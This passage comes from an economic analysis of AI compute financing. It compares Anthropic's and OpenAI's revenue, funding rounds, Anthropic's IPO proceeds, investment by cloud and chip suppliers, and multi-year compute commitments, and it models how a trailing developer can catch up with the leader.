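The paper's evidence on g is mixed. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Rival models from OpenAI and Google lost very little, which suggests a low g. Over the year, however, market shares moved a lot. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens on OpenRouter early in 2025, Google later reached just above 40%, and xAI then took substantial share from both with a single coding model.

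OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its data probably overstate how quickly most customers switch. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier paper using the same marketplace, that apps commonly use several models at once. Demirer and colleagues added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where just over half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their usage to one model, which suggests they were mainly experimenting with the other models. Customers like these might stay with a slightly worse developer for a long time and then leave all at once.

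The best-known case of a follower overtaking a leader doesn't fit the self-funded model at any plausible g. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic had a run rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025, when the two companies together had $6.5 billion, so OpenAI was 5.5 times as large. By August 2026 Anthropic was at about $65 billion and OpenAI at over $40 billion. A ratio above 1 stays above 1 when raised to any positive power, so a self-funded follower in this model can never overtake. Anthropic must have had more compute than its revenue could buy, or made better use of what it had, or both. (The reversal is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic books the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI books only its cut.)

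### Loosening the assumptions

Closing the gap is more expensive when developers own their chips, because they keep them from year to year. Suppose the leader starts with chips worth 100 and the follower with chips worth 50, and a quarter of the value wears out each year. The leader buys another 100 and ends the year with 175. The follower still needs 35.9 in outside money to keep the ratio the same. To catch up, it has to raise 123.4, compared with 85.9 if both companies rent, because it must also match what the leader bought in earlier years. But owning chips protects a follower that has a bad year. If it raises nothing, the leader ends the year with 3.4 times as much compute, compared with 7.1 times if both rent.

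OpenAI seems to be more a renter of compute than an owner. Friar calls its approach "partnering rather than owning", although a contract for several years of capacity works much like ownership. Old chips may also stay useful for longer than people expected. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips had been falling but then began to rise sharply, because there was enough demand to use every available chip.

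Higher rents matter if the follower pays more than the leader, for example because the leader signed long contracts before prices rose, but they do not change the ratio if both developers pay them. A follower that pays 25% more for the same compute needs 48.4 to hold the ratio and 110.9 to close the gap.

Some compute serves customers instead of improving models, which reduces how much the follower has to raise. If serving customers takes 30% of revenue, the leader has 76 of its 100 left for research and training. The follower has fewer customers to serve, so it can match that 76 by raising 70.3 instead of 85.9.

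A well-funded follower might also start a price war. In the extreme case, neither developer has earnings left to spend on compute. The leader then has only its 60 from investors, and the follower needs 30 to hold the ratio or 60 to close the gap. Both figures are lower than before, but investors who value companies by their revenue would presumably become less generous to both developers.

The follower probably would not win many customers by charging less. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model and found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens. At that rate, a price cut barely changes revenue but raises the total cost of serving tokens. They expect demand across the whole market to respond even less to price. They also found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet had only about 25%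 of tokens in December 2025, down from a peak of 45% in August. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, likewise concludes that a low price is not enough and that users will pay more for a significantly better model.

The model already includes one kind of diminishing returns to compute, because each doubling of the ratio adds the same 4.5 points but costs twice as much as the last. Customers' interest in extra points could diminish too. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each potential customer pays for a model only if it meets their minimum quality. A follower that has passed most customers' minimum loses little by being second best. OpenRouter usage provides some evidence of this. About 90% of tokens in December 2025 went to models that scored 0.6 or less on the intelligence index, when the best scored over 0.7. Programmers used much more capable models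 than translators did, so g is probably higher for a developer that sells mainly to programmers.

Algorithmic progress could make more difference than any of this. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Leaving aside a lower figure for small-scale training, these range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. If new algorithms spread immediately, a follower with half the compute can match the leader's current model in four to nine months, without buying any more chips. (The leader will have moved on by then, of course.)

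If the leader instead keeps its algorithms secret and they are six months ahead, the follower needs more compute than the leader to match its models. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, it needs 1.6 times as much and has to raise 144 instead of 85.9. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs 3.2 times as much and has to raise 302. Much of this money would buy information the leader already has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments, many of which a rival could skip if it knew the results. The follower might therefore gain more from hiring a few of the leader's researchers than from renting chips.

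## Share sales: Anthropic and OpenAI compared

OpenAI had much more revenue than Anthropic until early 2026. Anthropic has had more since that spring, so OpenAI has only recently become the follower. Neither has a rich parent company, so each has sold shares, or notes that convert into shares, to pay for what its revenue could not cover.

### Funding since 2023

In 2023 both companies got most of their outside money from cloud companies. Microsoft agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI over several years. Amazon put a first $1.25 billion into Anthropic in September, according to the transaction database Kando, and Google agreed to invest $2 billion. Anthropic had very little revenue at the time. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in December 2024, about ten times the level a year earlier, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed AI firm Anthropic valued at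 $61.5 billion after latest round*. So it was about $100 million at the end of 2023, when OpenAI's was $2 billion.

Amazon promised Anthropic another $4 billion in November 2024, which brought Amazon's total commitment to $8 billion. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors a month earlier.

In March 2025, Anthropic sold $3.5 billion of shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. That month, OpenAI arranged a $40 billion round, more than ten times as large, at a valuation of $300 billion. The Japanese investment group SoftBank was to provide $30 billion of it, but $10 billion of that depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September, when it reported run-rate revenue of over $5 billion (Anthropic, 2025). In November, Microsoft and Nvidia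 promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more at a valuation of around $350 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

By December 2025 OpenAI hoped to raise as much as $100 billion, but it was unclear whether investors would supply that much, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s new fundraising round*. In March 2026 they supplied $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion early in 2026, in a round led by Singapore's state fund GIC, and $65 billion in May. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, and included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*.

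| $ billions | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic compute | Anthropic raised | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI compute | OpenAI raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1 | – | 3.3 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 17.5, plus up to 15 promised | 13.1 | 17 | 41 |
| January–September 2026 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 95 | 10 (third quarter only) | 50 (forecast for full year) | 122 |
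| October–November 2026 | – | – | 117.6 | – | – | 11 |

Several of these figures are rough. The 2023 revenues are run rates, and the others are booked revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and its compute bill threefold, and the 2024 figures for both are calculated from those growth rates. Anthropic's fundraising totals for 2023 and 2024 include only money from Amazon and Google, and some of the money promised in 2025 may be counted again in 2026.

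OpenAI's 2024 revenue is estimated as a third of its 2025 forecast, because the company expected revenue to triple. Its compute bills for 2023 and 2024 are Dean's estimates for the leading developer. The 2025 bill is estimated as a third of Greg Brockman's $50 billion forecast for 2026, which is close to what OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft in 2025. The $41 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025 includes $1 billion from Disney but excludes the $6.6 billion of shares that employees sold that autumn at a $500 billion valuation, because the company received none of that money.

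### What Anthropic received from its listing

Every buyer in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) paid $83 a share. Buyers first paid $81.3 billion, but this was not the final total. News reports also give totals of $107.3 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on which shares they count.

| Shares sold | Number (millions) | Paid ($ billions) | Running total ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares from Anthropic | 956.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
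| Existing shares from the co-founders | 23.6 | 1.96 | 81.3 |
| New shares sold privately to technology companies | 313.3 | 26.0 | 107.3 |
| Further new shares taken by the banks | 147.0 | 12.2 | 119.5 |

The last row results from an option that companies usually give the banks running a share sale to buy extra shares at the offer price if demand is strong. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that the banks used the whole option. All the extra shares came from Anthropic.

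Anthropic received money from every row except the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* identifies the sellers in that row as the company's seven co-founders. Excluding their $1.96 billion, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees for about 8% of the company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* put its cash and similar holdings after the sale at $237.2 billion, before the banks exercised their option. The option brings that to about $249 billion.

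Anthropic's listing therefore brought in more than four-fifths of the $141.1 billion it had raised in its whole history up to then.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue and $5.3 billion in running costs other than compute, so its own earnings would have left nothing for compute. Investors paid the entire $7.3 billion compute bill and some of the salaries. The self-funding assumption therefore fails for the year before Anthropic took the lead.

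Investors' backing probably mattered even before the bills arrived. Anthropic typically buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead and records the cost only when the capacity becomes available, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. If it followed that schedule for most of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026, it placed the orders between late 2024 and mid-2025. It would then have been committing to spend $5.6 billion a quarter when its revenue was no more than about $1.25 billion a quarter. A supplier would accept such an order only if it expected Anthropic to grow very fast or trusted investors to cover the difference.

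Investors also valued Anthropic, the follower, at a higher multiple of revenue than OpenAI, the leader. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), so its valuation that autumn was about 39 times revenue. OpenAI was on course for a run rate of $20 billion, according to Kantrowitz's *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward* (2025), so its valuation was about 25 times revenue. Anthropic's multiple was nearly 1.6 times OpenAI's. In the hypothetical example above, a follower with the same revenue disadvantage (2.8 to 1) needed a multiple about 1.7 times the leader's to keep the ratio of compute unchanged.

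OpenAI spent about 2.5 times as much on compute as Anthropic in 2024, if Dean's estimate for that year is about right, and 2.3 times as much in 2025. Outside money kept the ratio between the two companies' compute spending roughly steady but did not close the gap. Over the same two years, OpenAI's revenue fell from about ten times Anthropic's to 2.8 times, and by mid-2026 it was smaller than Anthropic's.

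So Anthropic can't have overtaken OpenAI by having more compute. Its disadvantage in developing models may have been smaller than those bills suggest, because OpenAI also needed compute to serve ChatGPT's users, who numbered 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was only about $16 per user, so most of them probably paid nothing. Anthropic concentrated on businesses, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) describes it as racing ahead in coding and productivity tools. Outside capital kept Anthropic competing until a popular product let it overtake OpenAI.

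Anthropic also used less of investors' money than the size of its funding rounds suggests. Its operations brought in about $3.45 billion after capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Adding that to the $9.4 billion it had used on net by June gives roughly $13 billion used by the end of 2025. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025 alone, so Anthropic overtook a company that was spending much more outside money.

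Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than anyone, including Anthropic, seems to have planned. In October 2025 the company was aiming for annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). Its annualized revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion, while OpenAI probably had more than $5 billion, judging by its run rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI had about $10 billion in the third quarter, up around 50% from the second, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Those figures imply that OpenAI had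 about $6.7 billion in the second quarter.

A news report in late September seemed to contradict this by putting OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, close to Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of that month. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* cites the Financial Times as putting OpenAI's own figure at about $50 billion. Investors had raised that figure to nearly $70 billion to match the way Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies.

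If the investors did the adjustment properly, the two companies were almost level on Anthropic's method at the end of September. Anthropic's run rate then rose by $10 billion in October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, while OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same two-fifths gives $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic therefore had more revenue that quarter on either method, though its lead was much smaller on its own method.

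(Asianet Newsable also attributes August's estimate of $40 billion for OpenAI to this adjustment. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI would then have grown 75% in about six weeks. Four times its unadjusted third-quarter revenue is also $40 billion.)

The adjusted figure is better for comparing how much customers buy, but it overstates what a developer can spend on compute because cloud companies keep part of the price. Anthropic's reported revenue overstates what it can spend for the same reason.

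### When Anthropic's revenue began to cover its compute

Anthropic publishes a measure it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. It was 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 and has been above 1 since. The last column below gives a stricter measure, the share of each quarter's compute bill that revenue can cover after other running costs.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute ($ billions) | Operating result ($ billions) | Compute efficiency | Share of compute covered |
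|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | −2.8 | 0.69 | under 5% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | 1.4 | about 50% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | 2.08 | 117% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | 1.7 | 94% |

On the stricter test, Anthropic went within six months from having almost nothing for compute to paying its whole compute bill, but it has passed that test in only one quarter. In the third quarter its revenue rose 47% and its compute bill rose 77%, partly because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

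Anthropic's third quarter looks better when measured by adjusted operating profit, which leaves out non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. CNN Chile puts that profit at $4.1 billion for the first nine months, including about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. By this measure, Anthropic could have covered about 125% of the quarter's compute costs.

Some of Anthropic's cash also comes indirectly from its investors. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company earned more than $1 billion in interest on its reserves in the first half of 2026. American accounting rules normally count interest received as operating cash flow, so roughly a quarter of the $3.9 billion that Anthropic's operations brought in was probably a return on money it had raised and not yet spent. Even without the interest, operations brought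 in nearly $3 billion, a large change from a year in which investors paid for all of Anthropic's compute.

Whether this lasts depends on revenue growth. Anthropic would need about $100 billion of revenue in the twelve months after September 2026 to pay the $69.8 billion due under its contracts and its other costs at their third-quarter level. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, so fairly modest growth by its standards would be enough. Its reserves could cover a bad year.

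Anthropic's need for cash may also rise faster than its compute bill. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly everything. Tully reports that the company is starting to buy chips for some data centres that others run. A company pays for chips when it buys them but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so the need for outside money will appear in Anthropic's cash flow before it appears in its operating result.

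### OpenAI's dependence on investors

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 24 times Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes, which warns that accounting differences limit the comparison. If that ratio is right, OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Even excluding a few billion dollars in possible non-cash expenses, it would still have lost about as much as it took in from customers.

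Most of OpenAI's compute money must therefore come from investors. Brockman's forecast of $50 billion for compute in 2026 supports the same conclusion without relying on the loss figure. If OpenAI's revenue stays at its November level to the end of the year, its total for 2026 will be roughly $35 billion, which would not cover the compute bill, even before staff pay.

The forecast also implies that OpenAI will spend more on compute than Anthropic despite having less revenue. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in nine months. Even if its bill doubled in the fourth quarter, it would spend less than $40 billion over the year. Measured by dollars spent in 2026, outside capital has more than made up for OpenAI's lower revenue. This compares a forecast with actual costs, and a dollar may not buy the same amount of compute at both companies, but OpenAI's spending would have to fall more than a fifth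 short of its forecast for Anthropic to spend more.

OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that was available to spend, it could cover more than two years of losses at the third-quarter rate without another funding round. OpenAI may need cash faster than its operating loss suggests because, according to EconoTimes, it buys chips and servers directly more often than Anthropic does. That account does not quite fit Friar's description of OpenAI's approach as partnering. At the end of 2025, Mint reported that OpenAI expected to use more than $200 billion of cash through 2030, which is more than it has now.

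How soon OpenAI must raise more money depends mostly on its revenue, which has stalled. Its run rate in November was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter, largely because customers were unimpressed by its newest model, GPT-6.2, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT advertising brings in $3 billion a year at its current rate, less than the company lost in an average month of the third quarter. OpenAI's spending plans assumed much faster growth, so investors are now covering a larger share of its compute costs than it intended.

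### What investors paid for each company

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff can acquire through options and similar rights. That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. OpenAI's autumn round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion.

On those figures, OpenAI got the higher multiple as the follower, as Anthropic had a year before. Investors who expected a runaway leader would have given the leader the higher multiple. But the difference may come entirely from accounting. If OpenAI counted revenue by Anthropic's method, its quarterly revenue would be an estimated $14 billion and its multiple would be about 22, the same as Anthropic's.

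Anthropic's multiple has also changed. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026), and traded near $82 about a week before 1 December. By 3 December they were 45% above the offer price, which made Anthropic worth about 32 times the same revenue. The difference between multiples of 22 and 31 is therefore weak evidence that investors prefer either company, especially since only Anthropic's price changes daily.

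The sums raised differ far more than the multiples. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation after some investors objected, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026), and then cut the target to $20 billion. It had secured $11 billion by early November, and *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (The Paypers, 2026) mentions a later offer to wealthy individuals that might bring the total to $20 billion. Anthropic raised nearly eleven times the $11 billion OpenAI had secured, though its quarterly revenue was only 1.7 times OpenAI's.

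Anthropic sold shares to the public, while OpenAI approached investors privately. Buyers ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer, though investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of their order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out a listing in 2026 because he thought the company needed more time on AI safety. Some of the investors OpenAI approached wanted to see the price of Anthropic's shares before committing more money, and technology shares were also falling.

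Private sales can also be large. OpenAI's private round in March was larger than Anthropic's public and private sales in November combined. From January to November, Anthropic raised about $213 billion and OpenAI $133 billion, a ratio of 1.6 to 1, which is very close to the ratio of their third-quarter revenues. Over the whole year, investors gave the two companies almost the same amount per dollar of revenue, a little over $3.

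In the arithmetic above, equal terms like these preserve the leader's revenue advantage. OpenAI could still outspend Anthropic on compute in 2026 because it raised most of its money early and spent it much faster. If both companies spent everything they raised, Anthropic could buy more compute. Anthropic's reserves were far larger at the end of November than in June, while OpenAI's had grown by less than one quarter's operating loss.

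The autumn round also exposes a weakness in that arithmetic, which assumes that a follower can sell any fraction of itself at a given multiple. To match the $117.6 billion that Anthropic received, OpenAI would have had to sell 9.4% of the company at $1.25 trillion, but it found buyers for only 0.9%. A follower would probably have to accept a much lower price to sell ten times as many shares, so a high valuation on a small sale is a poor guide to how much compute it could finance.

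## Cloud and chip companies as investors, suppliers and guarantors

A developer that can't sell enough shares to ordinary investors may still get money from the companies that sell it compute. Those companies profit from the developer's orders as well as its shares, so they may accept terms that a pension fund would refuse. They can also help without paying anything up front, by promising to cover a lender's losses if the developer stops paying.

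### Amazon's deal with Anthropic

Amazon first funded Anthropic with loans, putting $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and by early 2026 those notes were turning into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, subject to milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By October it had invested about $18 billion and had up to $15 billion still to provide, Hindustan Times reports.

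Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

Amazon has to buy chips and build data centres before most of those payments arrive. It also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers the compute, so Anthropic can borrow more as its bills rise. The line closes thirty months after Anthropic's listing, around May 2029.

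Amazon records Anthropic's payments for compute as cloud revenue. It also sells Claude to its own cloud customers, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. A customer's money can therefore go to Amazon, on to Anthropic and back to Amazon as payment for chips. Sales of Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

If Amazon provides the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, it will cover 30% of the minimum Anthropic has to pay Amazon, or about three years' worth. Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more. Together, these would cover 38% of Anthropic's $114.5 billion minimum with Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

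A supplier's investment in a developer can pay for chips even if the developer spends the money with that same supplier. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the $10 billion on computing that costs the cloud company $7 billion to provide. That $7 billion is new capital, because it bought chips, buildings and electricity that the developer couldn't otherwise have paid for. The other $3 billion left the cloud company as an investment and returned as profit, although no outside customer paid anything.

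The circulating part can be much larger for a chip company. Broadcom reported a gross margin of 69% across chips and software in the spring of 2026. At that margin, $10 billion of products costs $3.1 billion to supply, so a supplier with products to spare can take a $10 billion stake quite cheaply. But if another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the supplier gives up the full $10 billion.

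### Why suppliers back rivals

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI figures below are totals the companies had announced by March 2026. The figures for Anthropic exclude the $26 billion of shares that suppliers bought alongside its listing.

| Investor | Put into Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment | Put into OpenAI | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
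| Amazon | $18 billion, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion | Up to $50 billion | About $138 billion |
| Google | $23 billion, up to $20 billion more | At least $114.5 billion | – | – |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | About $13 billion | $250 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | Mostly through cloud companies | $30 billion | Mostly through cloud companies |
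| SoftBank | – | – | About $60 billion | – |

SoftBank is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and also an OpenAI customer. SoftBank and Microsoft together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

A supplier with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic is hedged if customers move from ChatGPT to Claude, because it loses orders from one developer and gains them from the other. It also has a reason to keep both in business, since a single surviving buyer could demand lower prices. Broadcom's five largest end customers account for about 45% of its sales, and it warns shareholders that losing one could seriously damage the business.

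Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to help buyers with financing because its competitor Nvidia does, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

But the cloud companies have a reason to limit the computing capacity they supply to AI developers, since they sell competing models. Anthropic complained in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic had to use other suppliers, which raised its costs.

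Suppliers did a lot to narrow the funding gap between Anthropic and OpenAI when Anthropic was small. In 2023, Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $6 billion, about 60 times its annualised revenue at the end of that year. Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI was five times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the same point.

Later funding tracked revenue more closely. Nvidia's pledge to Anthropic in November 2025 was slightly more than Anthropic's annualised revenue, and its investment in OpenAI the following February was about 1.2 times OpenAI's. When funding is this similar relative to revenue, the leader keeps its advantage. Amazon offered OpenAI, still the leader in February, twice its annualised revenue. Its April offer to Anthropic was less than Anthropic's annualised revenue, though Amazon already had a large stake in the company.

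Some supplier financing also gets more expensive when a developer does badly, so it suits a follower that is growing fast much better than one that has stalled. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can sell Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes to help pay for leased chips. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. In that case, Broadcom can also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which turns $10 billion of notes into $11.8 billion of shares.

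### Compute commitments as borrowing

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. This is roughly a similar financial burden to a loan of $74 billion, which is about what ten yearly payments of $11 billion are worth today at an interest rate of 8%.

A loan would give Anthropic cash immediately, while the commitment only gives it capacity in later years. The supplier, not Anthropic, can use the commitment to borrow, by showing lenders the payments it expects to receive.

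Some of the contracts bind Anthropic much more firmly than others. The terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the yearly averages are calculated from them.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | $32 billion | No, except on default |
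| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | $37 billion at full delivery | Yes, at 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | $16 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | $11 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | $7 billion | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
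| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | – | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | – | Partly |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | From 2027 | – | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

The five contracts with yearly averages add up to about $103 billion a year, more than Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Payments will start lower and rise as suppliers deliver. More than a third of that total is for SpaceXAI, under a contract Anthropic can end at short notice if growth disappoints. SpaceXAI can end it too, which gives Anthropic less security.

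Anthropic's firm contracts leave it little room to save money in a bad year. At least two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware. It could shift some chips from research to serving customers, but it would still owe the minimum payments.

Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so small errors in forecasting growth become large errors in spending. If a developer expects revenue to triple every year and it only doubles, an order placed a year ahead will be 1.5 times as large as needed, and one placed 18 months ahead will be 1.8 times as large. In Amodei's own example, where revenue grows fivefold instead of tenfold, the orders would be 2 to 2.8 times as large as needed.

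Developers that order too little compute have to buy expensive short-term capacity or turn customers away. A leading developer can show suppliers the sales that will pay for a big order, even if growth slows somewhat. Suppliers take more risk on a developer that is trying to catch up, because it has to order for sales it doesn't have yet.

### Why the reported totals differ

Between late September and mid-November 2026, journalists reported totals for Anthropic's commitments that ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion.

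| Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Six suppliers, from a confidential draft |
| October | Over $600 billion | A newer draft, including Nscale and Lambda |
| Late October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimate for later chip capacity |
| Late October | $782–807 billion | Every contract named in the public filing, plus the same estimate |
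| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own table of obligations |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same table, updated |

CNA's $518 billion is the sum of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. About 80% of that sum is for the four contracts that Anthropic can't easily leave. Adding $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda gives $604 billion, which fits the total of over $600 billion.

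By the time of the public filing, the xAI contract (by then under the name SpaceXAI) had grown by $36 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and Google's by $3.4 billion, bringing the total to $657 billion. Tom's Hardware also counts $125–150 billion that Anthropic expected to pay for capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, raising the total to $782–807 billion.

Fortune got the range of $542–567 billion by adding the same estimate to $417 billion of agreements. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed those agreements by the end of 2025, while Hindustan Times reports that it signed them after that. The later date is more plausible, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at the end of 2025.

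Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, in a table it had left blank in every earlier version of the prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) attributes about $320 billion of this to purchase commitments, so most of the rest is presumably leases. The contracts Anthropic named add up to much less than this total, so the table probably also includes other agreements and interest on the leases.

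The latest figure, $900.9 billion, includes $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed amounts. If Anthropic pays for all of this, the total will be a little over $1 trillion.

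OpenAI's plans have been at least as large. In November 2025 Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February 2026 it was reportedly telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion, or roughly $450 billion, is due through 2030. OpenAI therefore planned to spend about a third more over a similar period, though Anthropic will probably sign further contracts before 2030. The $500 billion Stargate project is a poor comparison because OpenAI expects to share its cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX.

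### A separate company to own the chips

Lenders may hesitate to give a young developer tens of billions of dollars to spend as it likes. They have more protection if they lend to a special-purpose vehicle that owns the chips, especially if a richer company guarantees part of the debt.

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led such a financing, the Big Sky deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the vehicle borrows $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to pay the interest and repay the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion expected by summer 2027, so they never have much more at risk than the value of the equipment delivered so far.

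Broadcom confirms in its quarterly report to regulators that on 8 June it agreed to guarantee a customer's lease payments over five-year terms, up to $29 billion. The report does not name the customer. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, identified it as Anthropic by comparing the report with an April filing in which Broadcom named the company, and with the public announcement of the lease. A press release from Apollo (2026) confirms the size of the deal, $35 billion.

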